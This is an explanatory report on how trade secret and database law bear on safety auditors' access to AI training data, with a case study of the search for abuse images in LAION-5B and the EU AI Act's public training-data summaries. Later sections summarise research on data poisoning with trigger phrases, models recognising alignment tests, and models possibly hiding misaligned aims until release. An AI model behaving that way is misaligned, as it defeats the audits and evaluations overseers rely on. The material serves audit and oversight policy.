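# Intellectual Property and Access to AI Training Data for Safety Audits

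## Which rights cover training data, and why they reward secrecy

Training data is all the material that developers use to build an AI model. Most of it is text and images for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. The rest includes fine-tuning examples, ratings by human reviewers, and synthetic data generated by other models. The data pipeline is the process of collecting this material, filtering it, mixing it in chosen proportions and feeding it to the model in some order. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) observes that companies mostly keep all of this to themselves. Many cite trade secrets as the reason.

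That is a problem for outsiders who want to check whether a model is dangerous. Intellectual property law gives developers a strong reason not to publish parts of the data pipeline, but only a weak reason to refuse an auditor who has promised secrecy, though this claim still has to be checked against the cases. When a developer refuses even that auditor, fear of copyright suits may well explain the refusal better than fear of rivals.

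### What a safety auditor might ask for

A safety audit is an examination, by someone other than the developer's own team, of whether a model is dangerous or whether the developer built it as claimed. An auditor can learn a good deal just by prompting the model. Some questions need the data, though, and Hall and colleagues find little agreement on which kinds of access are necessary or sufficient. An auditor might ask for:

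- the names of the datasets, which show whether a source with known problems went in;
- the proportions of the mixture, for instance how much of the text is computer code or chemistry papers;
- the filtering rules, meaning the word lists, classifiers and thresholds that decide what stays out;
- the data itself, to search for abuse imagery, planted text, or copies of the tests on which the developer reports its scores;
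- the training logs, which record what the model saw and when, and which let the auditor check the developer's other answers.

Few audits need all five. An auditor checking whether a developer removed papers on enhancing viruses needs the filtering rule and a way to search the remaining data, but not the exact proportions of the mixture, which a rival would probably value most. An auditor checking a developer's account of the whole training run needs far more, perhaps everything.

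### When data counts as a trade secret

EU countries had no common definition of a trade secret until 2016, as Dubey (2026), in *Trade Secret Protection in the European Union*, recounts. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016), usually called the Trade Secrets Directive, supplied one. Information qualifies if it meets three conditions:

1. It is secret, in the sense that people who normally deal with that kind of information do not generally know it and cannot readily get it.
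2. It has commercial value because it is secret.
3. The person lawfully in control of it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

US federal law sets nearly the same test. The United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021) requires the owner to have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. The information must also have independent economic value because other people who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The statute lists "compilations" among the things that can qualify, which helps owners who want to protect a dataset.

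Nobody has to register a trade secret, and no office checks whether something qualifies as one. A developer who cites trade secrecy in reply to an auditor is therefore making a claim that usually no court has tested.

Trade secret protection is also weaker than patent protection. In both the EU and the US, a rival may arrive at the same mixture independently or work it out by studying a product it lawfully obtained, though in the EU a contract can forbid such study. Unlike a patent owner, the owner of a trade secret can't publish it and still sue the people who copy it.

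The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984) shows why trade secret law rewards secrecy. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health, safety and environmental data to register pesticides, and it objected when Congress let the agency use the data for other companies' applications and release much of it to the public. The court reasoned that the right to exclude others is central to a trade secret, and that an owner loses this right by disclosing the secret to people who have no duty to keep it confidential. The right is lost even if the owner can still use the data, because its value lay in the competitive advantage it gave.

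Suppose a developer posts the proportions of its training mixture on its website. People in the field now know them, so the information is no longer secret and can no longer have value because of its secrecy. A rival can copy the mixture without stealing anything or breaking a promise, and the developer has no claim to bring. A later court order cannot repair the loss either, because under the EU directive, courts cannot enforce a ban on using information that has entered the public domain through no fault of the defendant.

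A developer can give a regulator, court or auditor confidential access to its entire data pipeline and still own the trade secret, provided the recipient has a duty not to pass the information on, for example under a confidentiality agreement. A US judgment in the online collection of WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, holds that secrecy survives when the owner reveals the secret "in confidence, and under an implied obligation not to use or disclose it". Companies rely on this every day, since their own employees have to know their secrets. If the recipient breaks the duty of confidence, the owner can sue. In the US, an auditor who sold a developer's trade secret to a competitor could also go to prison for up to ten years.

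### Can a list of public sources be secret?

Much pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's free archive of the web that every serious AI developer knows about. A dataset built from such public parts can still be a trade secret, because the EU definition covers information that is secret "as a body or in the precise configuration and assembly of its components".

A close American parallel is the Eleventh Circuit's decision in *Compulife Software Inc. v. Newman* (2024). Compulife kept an encrypted database of life insurance rates and let anyone get individual quotes from it through a website. Competitors used an automated program to collect between 3 million and 43.5 million quotes. The court accepted that individual quotes were not trade secrets because they were public, but found that the whole compilation was a trade secret because no human could have gathered it by hand through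 the website. The analogy with training data is imperfect because Compulife's database also held rates that were not public, and Compulife often got rates from insurers before their release.

Some items on the auditor's list are more likely than others to qualify as trade secrets. The fact that a developer used Common Crawl and Wikipedia is the weakest candidate, because the EU definition excludes trivial information and whatever people in the trade already know. An unusual source, such as an overlooked archive of good mathematics, is a stronger candidate because rivals would want to know about it. Proportions and filtering rules are strong candidates even when every source is public, because developers find them through expensive trial and error. Individual web pages are not secret, but a cleaned collection could be a trade secret, and ratings that a developer paid people to write almost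 certainly are.

If a developer downloaded pirated books, it is doubtful whether it is "lawfully in control" of those copies, though it presumably still controls its knowledge of how it mixed and filtered them. No case in this area seems to have settled what such a developer lawfully controls.

### The EU database right

Copyright in the contents of a training set mostly belongs to the writers, photographers and programmers whose work the developer collected. In the European Union, a separate right can protect the collection itself, whether or not its contents are original. The Database Directive (*Directive 96/9/EC*, 1996) lets the maker of a database stop others from extracting or reusing all or a substantial part of its contents if the maker can show a substantial investment in obtaining, verifying or presenting them.

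The European Court of Justice (2004) addressed which investments count in four judgments about football fixture lists and horse racing data that betting companies had used without a licence. One of the cases was a suit by the British Horseracing Board against the bookmaker William Hill. The court held that money spent seeking out and collecting existing material counts, but money spent creating the material does not. The football leagues lost because they had created the fixtures themselves, and listing them cost almost nothing extra.

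By that logic, a large, well-indexed web crawl is a good candidate for the right. A set of synthetic conversations is a poor one, however much computing it took, unless the developer also spent heavily on checking or organising them afterwards. Even that spending might not count, since the court treated checks on racehorses before their entry in a list as part of creating the data. A training set must also be a "database", with separate items that a user can retrieve one by one. Text that a developer has chopped up and shuffled for training may not qualify.

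The court held that the database right survives publication, so the maker's permission remains necessary even after the maker has opened the database to the public. The right lasts fifteen years from completion, and if the maker publishes within that time, a new fifteen-year term runs from publication. If anything, the database right therefore rewards openness rather than secrecy.

Under the EU Database Directive, even a temporary transfer of a substantial part of a database to another medium counts as extraction, so an auditor who wants to take a copy away needs the maker's consent or some other legal basis. There does not seem to be a public case of an AI developer citing its own database right to refuse an audit, although a refusal in private correspondence would not be visible. Most of the largest developers would struggle to make this argument, because the right belongs only to makers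 based in the EU or in a country that has an agreement with it. *Sui generis protection of non-creative databases* (2023) describes the right as a "worldwide novelty" when it was introduced, and the US Congress never created an equivalent. American copyright can cover an original selection or arrangement of facts, but it does not protect the labour of collecting them.

A developer can also infringe someone else's database right. If it copied most of a European company's database of medical case reports, for example, the company's right would apply even if the database was on the open web. The right also covers repeated, systematic copying of small parts that together damage the investment in the database. Since 2019, EU law has permitted text and data mining of material that the miner can lawfully access, unless the rightsholder opts out, which reduces the legal risk without removing it.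 A developer in this position has a strong reason to keep its sources secret, and that reason is unrelated to protecting its own intellectual property.

### Disclosures that the law already allows

Trade secret law does not generally block a public authority that has its own power to demand information. The European Union's Trade Secrets Directive does not affect EU or national rules that require companies to disclose trade secrets, to the public or to authorities, in the public interest. It treats acquiring a trade secret as lawful when other law requires or allows it, and its preamble mentions statutory audits. Officials who receive the secrets remain bound by any existing duties of confidentiality. Courts must also dismiss a claim against someone who revealed wrongdoing to protect the general public interest.

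None of this gives an auditor a right to see the training data. The directive removes an objection to disclosure, but a duty to disclose has to come from another law. Without such a law, an independent research group has to persuade the developer, who may refuse for any reason.

The Database Directive is more restrictive as written. It lets member states allow extraction for public security or for an administrative or judicial procedure, but only by lawful users of databases already available to the public. An unpublished training set falls outside this exception, so a regulator would have to rely on powers under other laws.

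In the US, the federal trade secrets chapter, which WIPO reproduces, does not prohibit otherwise lawful activity by government bodies. It also gives individuals immunity for disclosing a trade secret in a sealed court filing, or in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This helps an engineer who believes her employer is breaking a safety statute. The immunity does not help with a routine audit, because nobody yet suspects a violation and building a dangerous model may not violate any law. It also does not excuse breaking into a system to get the evidence.

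American legislators can go further if they give companies advance notice. In Monsanto's case, the U.S. Supreme Court treated trade secrets as property, for which the government must pay if it takes them. But it found that Monsanto had no such claim over data it submitted after the 1978 amendments took effect, because the statute by then specified how the agency could use and disclose that data. The government might owe compensation only for data submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law guaranteed confidentiality. So a legislature can probably make disclosure of safety data a condition of selling a product, as long as the condition is rationally related to a legitimate government interest and companies know the terms beforehand. How far that reasoning applies to AI is in dispute, notably in xAI's challenge to California's disclosure law.

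### Motives for refusing

A developer may withhold information for a competitive motive, because rivals could use it, or for a liability motive, because it could serve as evidence against the developer. Trade secret law exists to serve the competitive motive. The liability motive arises in the lawsuits that authors and publishers are bringing over copied works, where a plaintiff would want to start with a list of datasets.

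A developer could argue that trade secret law also protects information kept secret to avoid liability. A court would probably reject the argument, though the legal wording gives it some support. The preamble to the EU directive counts information as valuable where its unlawful disclosure would harm the holder's "business or financial interests", and losing a lawsuit would harm those. The American definition refers to people who could obtain economic value from disclosure, and a plaintiff is arguably such a person. But the directive's preamble also requires a legitimate interest in confidentiality, and it is hard to see how hiding an infringement from its victim could be legitimate. The U.S. Supreme Court, for its part, described the value of a trade secret as the advantage it gives over competitors.

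The two motives can be told apart because they predict different behaviour. A developer that worries about rivals should worry much less when the recipient is not a rival and owes a duty of secrecy. That duty helps much less if the developer worries about lawsuits, because a plaintiff can ask a court to order the auditor to hand over its notes, and an auditor who finds an infringement might report it. The safest course for that developer is to make sure no outsider ever holds a written record.

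This test can mislead, because a developer may have competitive fears that a confidentiality agreement doesn't remove. It may honestly doubt that a small audit firm can keep hackers out. It may also worry about an auditor who has studied the pipelines of four companies and then takes a job at a fifth, since the law lets employees carry their general skills and experience with them. These fears are reasonable, because a leaked secret can't be made secret again.

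Contracts with data suppliers can also restrict what auditors see. If a publisher licenses its archive on condition that the terms stay secret, a developer willing to show them to an auditor may breach the contract by doing so. The usual remedies are to ask the supplier for consent or to write an exception for auditors into the next contract. A statutory duty to disclose would normally resolve the remaining cases.

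Privacy is a good reason to limit auditors' access to training data, particularly data from users' conversations or from a hospital that fine-tunes a model on patient records. Even if an auditor promises secrecy, the patients never agreed to let the auditor read their files, and European data protection law applies to the auditor too. The developer can reasonably insist on redaction, or on a method that lets the auditor answer their question without receiving the records.

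Developers also have a security reason to keep training data secret. Someone who knows which websites a developer collects can plant text there to try to corrupt the next model, and someone who knows the filtering rules can write text that gets past them. Hall and colleagues concede that hiding how a system works can make it harder to attack, but they object to secrecy as the main defence. Security researchers have held since Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote on military ciphers in 1883 that a system should stay safe even when the enemy knows its design, and decades of experience have taught them that closed systems tend to keep their flaws. An auditor would want to know if a filter works only while its rules are secret, because such a filter is weak.

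The same researchers normally tell the developer about a flaw privately, allow time for a repair, and then publish. So the security argument is a fair reason to keep filtering rules off a public website, but a poor reason to keep them from a competent auditor, unless the auditor's own computers are insecure.

### How much secrecy is worth protecting

The case for trade secrets is mostly about investment. A developer may spend months and a great deal of computing power finding out which mixture of data makes a better model, and a competitor who reads the answer can skip that work. If that happened routinely, developers would have less reason to do the work themselves. Smaller companies might suffer most, since they rely on trade secrets even more than large ones, according to the EU directive's preamble. The preamble also says that legal protection makes it safer for companies to share what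 they know with research partners. This helps auditors too, because a developer that can sue over a leak takes less risk in giving them access.

*Into Uncharted Waters* (Kilic, 2024), a paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI, argues that trade secret protection has grown too broad. Kilic writes that companies can now easily claim trade secrecy over source code, algorithms, training materials and datasets, and that outsiders find the claim hard to dispute. Trade secrets largely lack the defined limits and exceptions that apply to patents and copyright. Kilic wants legislators to add exceptions for the public interest.

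Kilic's argument draws partly on the history of TRIPS, the 1995 world trade agreement on intellectual property. During the negotiations, the United States tried and failed to have trade secrets count as property. The final text refers only to "undisclosed information" and ties its protection to the rules against unfair competition. European law still does not treat trade secrets as an exclusive right. Even in the United States, the 2016 act that let companies sue over trade secrets in federal court provides that its amendments are not a law "pertaining to intellectual property" for the purposes of other federal acts. A developer that cites intellectual property to refuse an auditor is therefore relying on a classification of trade secrets that much of the world never accepted.

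Kilic argues persuasively that companies can easily claim trade secrecy. A developer that cites it when refusing a request faces no penalty if the claim is wrong. The EU directive lets courts act against abusive lawsuits, but a company that refuses to answer an auditor doesn't file one. New exceptions would help whistleblowers and journalists, who otherwise risk being sued. They would do less for auditors, whose usual problem is that companies don't have to give them access. Auditors need companies to have a duty to disclose, and narrowing the definition of a trade secret does not create one.

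Three questions are worth asking whenever a developer refuses an auditor's request: what the auditor needed, what reason the developer gave, and whether that reason still holds if the only person who sees the information has a duty to keep it secret.

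## What auditors find when they can read the data: the LAION-5B image dataset

A developer's reasons for refusing an auditor access to training data matter only if the auditor needs the data. Many auditors instead prompt the finished model, which can miss serious problems. The clearest example is LAION-5B, a public dataset of links to images. Anyone could download it, so a researcher who suspected that it linked to illegal images could search it without asking permission.

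### Searching for images that researchers may not look at

LAION, a German nonprofit, built LAION-5B from Common Crawl. LAION (2023) said the dataset had more than 5.85 billion entries and stressed that it held only links to images. Each link came with a caption and a few automatic scores, including an estimate of how likely the image was to be sexually explicit. Developers had to download the images themselves to train on them. Stable Diffusion, a popular family of image generators, was trained on parts of the dataset.

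According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*, public chats show that LAION's leaders knew as early as 2021 that its data might include child abuse images. Nobody had measured the problem, partly because researchers cannot legally search for such images.

David Thiel, then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, started work on LAION-5B in September 2023. Fortune (2023) reports that another researcher had tipped him off after noticing keywords in the image descriptions. Thiel (2023) published the results that December in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material).

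The search relied on hashes, which are short fingerprints that a computer calculates from an image. A cryptographic hash changes completely if anyone alters the file at all. A perceptual hash stays much the same when someone resizes or recompresses the picture. Microsoft's PhotoDNA service uses perceptual hashes to compare pictures with databases of known abuse images. Thiel described the steps in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*:

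1. He selected the entries most likely to be illegal, mainly by their scores for explicit content, and sent the links to PhotoDNA. Microsoft's service fetched the pictures, so they never reached Stanford's computers.
2. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which has permission to view such material, checked the matches and removed false alarms.
3. He used the confirmed matches to find entries with similar content, relying on numerical descriptions of the images that came with the dataset. This produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates for PhotoDNA.
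4. A classifier from the child safety organisation Thorn looked for abuse images that were not yet in any database, and the Canadian centre checked its top results.
5. He compared the cryptographic hashes in the dataset with a list from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the US.

Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* confirms that the researchers never viewed abuse images. The first sample, which came from the tip, produced no matches. An auditor allowed only one query might have stopped there and concluded that the dataset contained no abuse images.

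Thiel went through more than 32 million entries, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). 404 Media reports 3,226 suspected CSAM images, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008.

### The dispute over the count, and the reissue

The true number is in dispute. About 30% of the links that Thiel checked were already dead, and he told Hendrix his gut feeling was that the true number was two to five times what he had found. LAION (2024) reports that it later compared the dataset with more than 16 million hashes from child protection groups and found 2,236 matches, including Thiel's 1,008. LAION calls this an upper bound because many of the links are probably dead by now.

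LAION's figure is an upper bound only for images that the child protection groups already knew about, and it excludes resized copies because exact hashes miss them. Dead links also matter more to an auditor than to someone browsing the web today, because a developer who downloaded a picture in 2022 may have trained on it even if the website removed it a year later. To learn what went into a particular model, an auditor would want the files its developer downloaded, and the public list of links is only a substitute.

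LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023. It complained that it had learned of the findings from a Bloomberg journalist only a day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. The complaint is fair by the usual standards of security research.

The cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, came out in August 2024 with about 5.5 billion pairs of links and captions. Thiel had pointed out that if LAION deleted only the illegal links, anyone could find them by comparing the old and new versions. To keep that part of the findings secret in an otherwise open audit, LAION also removed tens of millions of harmless links.

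Thiel also recommended withdrawing models built on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safety measures. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) relays a report that Runway, a company that had worked with Stable Diffusion's developer, removed version 1.5 from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Thiel estimated that thousands of models had already been derived from it.

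### Why nobody could repeat the search on a closed dataset

Thiel told Hendrix that he could do the analysis only because the developers had been open about their training material. He suspected that other image generators had the same problem to varying degrees. Developers that keep their training data private can run PhotoDNA on it themselves, and some may well do so, but outsiders have no links, pictures or hashes to check.

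Prompting a model is not a substitute for reading its training data. An image generator trained on legal pornography and ordinary photographs of children can combine the two, so an abusive output does not prove that the training data contained abuse images. Thiel's report says the illegal images may not have drastically changed the model's output. A clean output is also weak evidence that the data was clean, since a company that hosts its own model can block abusive prompts and discard abusive images before the user sees them.

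To repeat the search on a closed dataset, an auditor would need fingerprints of the images and a way to compare them with the databases. The auditor would not need the mixture proportions or the filtering rules, so a trade secret objection would be very weak if the auditor had promised secrecy. Fear of liability would be a stronger motive for refusing, because possessing these images is a crime in most countries. Thiel thought nobody was sure how such laws apply to a thousand pictures among billions, and a developer's lawyers may not want to test the question.

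### What each kind of access lets an auditor learn

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sorts access by what the auditor can see. Black-box access means sending prompts and reading the outputs. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model's weights (the numbers the developer adjusts during training) and activations (the values the model computes while handling a prompt), and also fine-tune the model. Grey-box access is anything in between, such as seeing the probability of each possible output.

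Casper and colleagues add a fourth kind, outside-the-box access, which is information about how the developer built and deployed the model, including training data, code, documentation and internal test results. They treat it as separate because even complete access to the weights does not let an auditor evaluate the data. It mainly helps auditors decide where to look for problems and trace known problems to their source.

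*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) instead divides access by stage of development and places less value on access to training data. Developers can build very different models from the same data, depending on the models' design and training. *Auditing AI*, by Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues, gives the example of hiring, where the same records can produce one system that discriminates by sex and another that doesn't. Auditors need access to the trained model to see how it behaves, so Cen and Alur make black-box access the minimum for any audit.

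The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Cen and Alur accept that prompting alone reveals nothing about a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice, and they see a role for auditing how a company acquires and cleans its data. They consider the training procedure, including the developer's training goals and quality checks, arguably more valuable intellectual property than the data.

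### Leaked tests, planted text and dangerous knowledge

Developers report their models' abilities using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. Researchers publish many of these online, where web crawlers collect them. A model trained on the questions and answers can score well from memory. Casper and colleagues mention this problem, called benchmark contamination, as one that access to data can help avoid. In a safety audit, a leaked exam on dangerous biology can make a model look more capable than it is, and a leaked test of whether it refuses harmful requests can make it look safer.

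An auditor without the training data can look for signs that it included a test question, for instance by checking whether the model completes the question word for word. If the model doesn't, the question may still have been in the data. An auditor with access can search the data for the question, although the search may miss paraphrased copies. Auditors can also avoid the problem by writing new questions and keeping them private. They therefore need the data to check scores that a developer has already published, but they can test the model again without it.

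Data poisoning means planting text in training data to change how a model behaves. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) studied models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 planted documents were enough to affect all of them, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models hard to poison. The models tested were much smaller than today's largest, and the main experiment planted a fairly harmless behaviour. In a related experiment, further training on clean data weakened the effect.

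Ordinary tests can miss a planted behaviour because it may appear only in response to a trigger phrase that the tester would have to guess. An auditor who reads the data can miss it too, since 250 documents are a tiny part of a web crawl. Access to the data helps most once someone has a suspect phrase or website, because the auditor can then search for it and see how much of it the model trained on. Records that a developer makes in advance also help. In 2023 LAION computed hashes of the pictures behind its links so that nobody could swap them unnoticed, and it later used those hashes to find the abuse images.

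The case for data access is less clear for hazardous knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous. Researchers have started filtering training data to limit what models can do, and *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) takes this work as its template. An auditor who only prompts a model cannot easily tell whether it lacks the knowledge or is refusing to share it. The difference matters because fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo most of a model's safety training, as Casper and colleagues report.

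Auditors could use the data to check whether the filter removed what the developer says it removed. But a more direct test is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous subject and see what it can then do. This requires access to the model, or at least to a service for fine-tuning it, but not to the original data. It also provides better evidence, because a model may gain dangerous knowledge by combining information from harmless papers that any filter would keep.

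### The case that auditors can do without the data

Every copy of an abuse image harms the child in it, so these images matter in a training set even if the model behaves well. Skeptics of data access can argue that the contents of a training set otherwise hardly matter when a model behaves well, since people are mostly harmed by what models do. Google made a related argument in 2021 while lobbying on the EU's draft AI Act, saying that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than reading its source code. Casper and colleagues call Google's claim unsubstantiated.

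Auditors can count, search and compare billions of documents that no one could read, which answers the objection that datasets are too large to audit. Thiel examined only about half of one percent of LAION-5B, and he used methods like these rather than reading in the ordinary sense. Such methods can also reveal things that a reader would never notice. The research project Knowing Machines looked at the scores LAION had used to decide whether a caption matched its picture. It found that raising the fairly arbitrary cut-off by just 0.01 would have removed more than 937 million pairs, about 16% of the dataset.

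The most serious objection is that dangerous data can look harmless. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that data which passes screening can still make a model misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developer did not intend. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) similarly reports that two automatic screens caught most of the openly bad advice in a comparison set but almost none of the text that misaligned a model. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) found that a model can pick up another model's preference for owls by training on number sequences generated by that model. An auditor could not detect this preference by reading the numbers, so a record of which model generated them would be more useful.

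*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI systems can predict misalignment from fine-tuning data alone. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, leading models that only read a sample of the data scored between 0.48 and 0.65. A structured method scored 0.80. In this method, an AI system inspected the dataset and rated how strongly it encouraged misbehaviour, and the rating was combined with how often each kind of failure had occurred in earlier experiments. The datasets had about 1,000 examples each, and a multiple-choice test measured misalignment, so real training runs may be harder to predict. For now, auditors can use these predictions to decide what to test, but not to conclude that a model is safe.

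So data inspection can't replace behavioural tests. But those tests are getting weaker because models increasingly recognise them. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported in 2025 that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 could often tell when it was in an alignment test. Apollo's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) adds that a model that has learned to hide its aims might show them halfway through training and conceal them by the time of release. Apollo now wants outsiders to inspect training data and intermediate versions of the model. It says it is very uncertain how likely this scenario is, and it has an interest in the answer because it plans to carry out such inspections itself. Still, training records are useful even if the scenario is unlikely, because a model can't hide them by behaving well on a test.

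### Which questions need the data

Some reviews need only a description. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) was written for METR, a research group that evaluates AI risks. It assesses Anthropic's reasoning solely from the company's internal report. Reviewers who work this way can find gaps in an argument, but they have to take the underlying facts on trust.

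| Audit question | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Does the released model help with dangerous requests? | The model, through prompts |
| Could someone restore a dangerous ability by fine-tuning? | The model, with permission to fine-tune it |
| Does the developer have a sensible filtering policy? | A description |
| Which other models generated the synthetic data? | A description, with records to back it up |
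| Did the filter remove what the developer says it removed? | The filtering rule and a search of the data |
| Did known abuse images go into training? | Fingerprints of the images |
| Did published test questions leak into training? | A text search of the data |
| Did text from a suspect source go into training? | A text search, and training logs to show when |

Auditors can answer every question in the table without taking a copy of the data away. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could work at the developer's offices or through a restricted connection, under confidentiality agreements like those financial auditors sign. They add that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit researchers from their competitors.

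Apollo distinguishes between training data, which is valuable mainly in bulk, and facts that fit in a sentence, such as the name of an unusual data source. A developer can protect the data by keeping the analysis on its own machines and limiting how much leaves them. A short fact is much harder to contain, because an auditor who has read it can't forget it. Contrary to the usual view of sensitivity, the description that a developer might offer as a compromise can therefore contain its most easily stolen secrets.

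## The EU's public summaries of training content

Developers who refuse to open their training data sometimes offer to describe it instead. Since August 2025, EU law has required every provider of a general-purpose AI model (one that can perform a wide range of tasks, such as a large language model) to publish such a description. Rivals can therefore read it as well as auditors, and neither has to promise secrecy. If trade secrets ever justify withholding facts about training data, they should justify withholding them from this description.

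### What the AI Act requires

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish "a sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". They must use a template from the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces the Act's rules on these models. Providers of free and open-source models have the same duty.

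Recital 107, in the Act's preamble, partly explains what "sufficiently detailed" means. The summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed" and should help people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, enforce their rights, for instance by listing the main datasets. It should also take account of the need to protect trade secrets.

The European Commission published the template on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty to publish summaries took effect. Its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) lists five purposes for the summary: enforcing copyright, protecting personal data, helping companies that build on a model judge how diverse its data is, supporting research, and keeping markets competitive. Safety is covered mainly under research, since academics might use the summaries to study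 the risks of the data. The template mainly helps people who suspect that a developer used their work or personal data.

Providers have had to publish a summary for new models since 2 August 2025, and they have until 2 August 2027 to publish one for older models. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office may check whether a provider filled in the summary form correctly, but it will not check whether particular works were in the training data.

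### The template, part by part

The Commission reduced the detail in most parts of the template to protect trade secrets. Text sizes are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Part of the template | What providers must publish | What they may leave out | Reduced to protect secrets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall size | One of three ranges for each type of content; for text, under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more | Exact sizes and the proportions of the mixture | Yes |
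| Public datasets | The name of each large dataset, with a link; a general description of the rest | Names of smaller datasets | No, because the datasets are public anyway |
| Licensed data | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video | Suppliers and contents | Yes |
| Other private datasets | Names, if publicly known; otherwise a general description | Names that are not yet public | Yes |
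| Data from the provider's own crawlers | Crawler names and behaviour, dates, kinds of website, and the top 10% of domains | Other domains and individual pages | Yes |
| User data | Whether the provider used any, from which services, and of what type | Amounts and contents | Yes |
| Synthetic data | Names of the marketed models that generated it, and some information about any others | Amounts and prompts | Yes |
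| Other sources, such as human ratings | A description in words | Anything more specific | No reason given |
| Processing | How the provider respects copyright opt-outs, and a general description of how it removes illegal content | Details of filters, and how it selects data | Yes |

The Commission left out the proportions of the training data mixture. That seems right for a public document, because rival developers would value them and few safety audits need them.

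The treatment of licensed data is harder to defend from an auditor's point of view. The Commission reasons that copyright holders already know about their own contracts, but an auditor was not a party to them. If a developer licensed a commercial archive of laboratory protocols, the auditor would see only a ticked box and the word "text".

Providers can also leave small datasets unnamed. A public dataset counts as large only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type that the provider used. A provider that trained on 10 trillion tokens of public text could therefore leave any dataset of up to 300 billion tokens unnamed. That limit is many times the size of all of English Wikipedia or a collection of virology papers.

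The rule on domains covers only websites that the provider crawled or paid someone to crawl. A provider that relies on Common Crawl must name and link to it as a public dataset but doesn't have to list the websites in it. If the provider said which edition it used, outsiders could look up the websites themselves.

A provider that crawls the web itself must list the top 10% of domains by the size of the content it took. Small and medium-sized companies need only list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, pointed out that the rule is unclear about whether to rank text, images and video separately or together, and about how to measure size. Video sites and text sites are hard to rank on one scale, and a provider can choose the method that reveals less. The European Commission repeats the 10%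 figure in its published answers to common questions but does not settle either point.

A copyright holder whose website is not on the list can ask the provider whether it used the site, but the Commission only recommends that providers answer.

### The blueprint that asked for more

A fuller template already existed. Open Future (2024), a European think tank that works on open access to knowledge, had drafted one with the Mozilla Foundation a year earlier, after talking to academics, campaigners and people in the industry. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025) compares the two. The Commission adopted the blueprint's categories of data and its coverage of every training stage, but it dropped much of the detail. The blueprint would have required:

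- exact figures for the size and composition of the data;
- substantial information about licensed data;
- a weighted list of the top 5% of domains, or 100,000 of them, for each type of content;
- technical descriptions of filtering, anonymisation, sampling and annotation.

The official rule on domains is in one respect the stricter of the two. Hugging Face's *EU Training Data Transparency* reports that in FineWeb, a public dataset of text from 4 million domains, the top 1,000 domains supply 13% of the pages and the top 10,000 supply 28%. For a crawl of that size, the official rule would produce a list of about 400,000 domains, but the list would not show whether a domain supplied a thousand pages or ten million.

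Of the information the summaries omit, an auditor would most need the technical descriptions. Open Future warned that a company could answer the question on illegal content with a phrase such as "appropriate state-of-the-art filtering mechanisms" and still comply. The official template also doesn't require providers to explain how they select data for reasons other than legality. Papers on making a virus spread more easily are generally legal to publish, so a developer need not disclose whether it filtered them out.

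Open Future blames industry lobbying and a wider retreat from regulation in Brussels. Lobbying may well have played a part, but Recital 107 ruled out a technically detailed summary before the AI Office began its consultation, and much of the blueprint is technical. Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* argues more convincingly that trade secrets cannot be a blanket excuse, since the recital calls for taking them into account, not for giving them priority.

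### From five summaries to eighty

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) sets out a method for grading the summaries. Blankvoort and Pandit work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin. Gahntz works for Mozilla and contributed to the brief behind the blueprint, so the graders had a view on how much developers should disclose.

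The scoring method splits the template into 242 small checks, called metrics, such as one for the provider's name and another for its contact details. Each check earns 1 point if the information is sufficient, half a point if it is partly sufficient and nothing otherwise, and important checks carry more weight. Averaging the results produces two scores. The transparency score covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and the usefulness score covers whether people can find the document, understand it and act on it.

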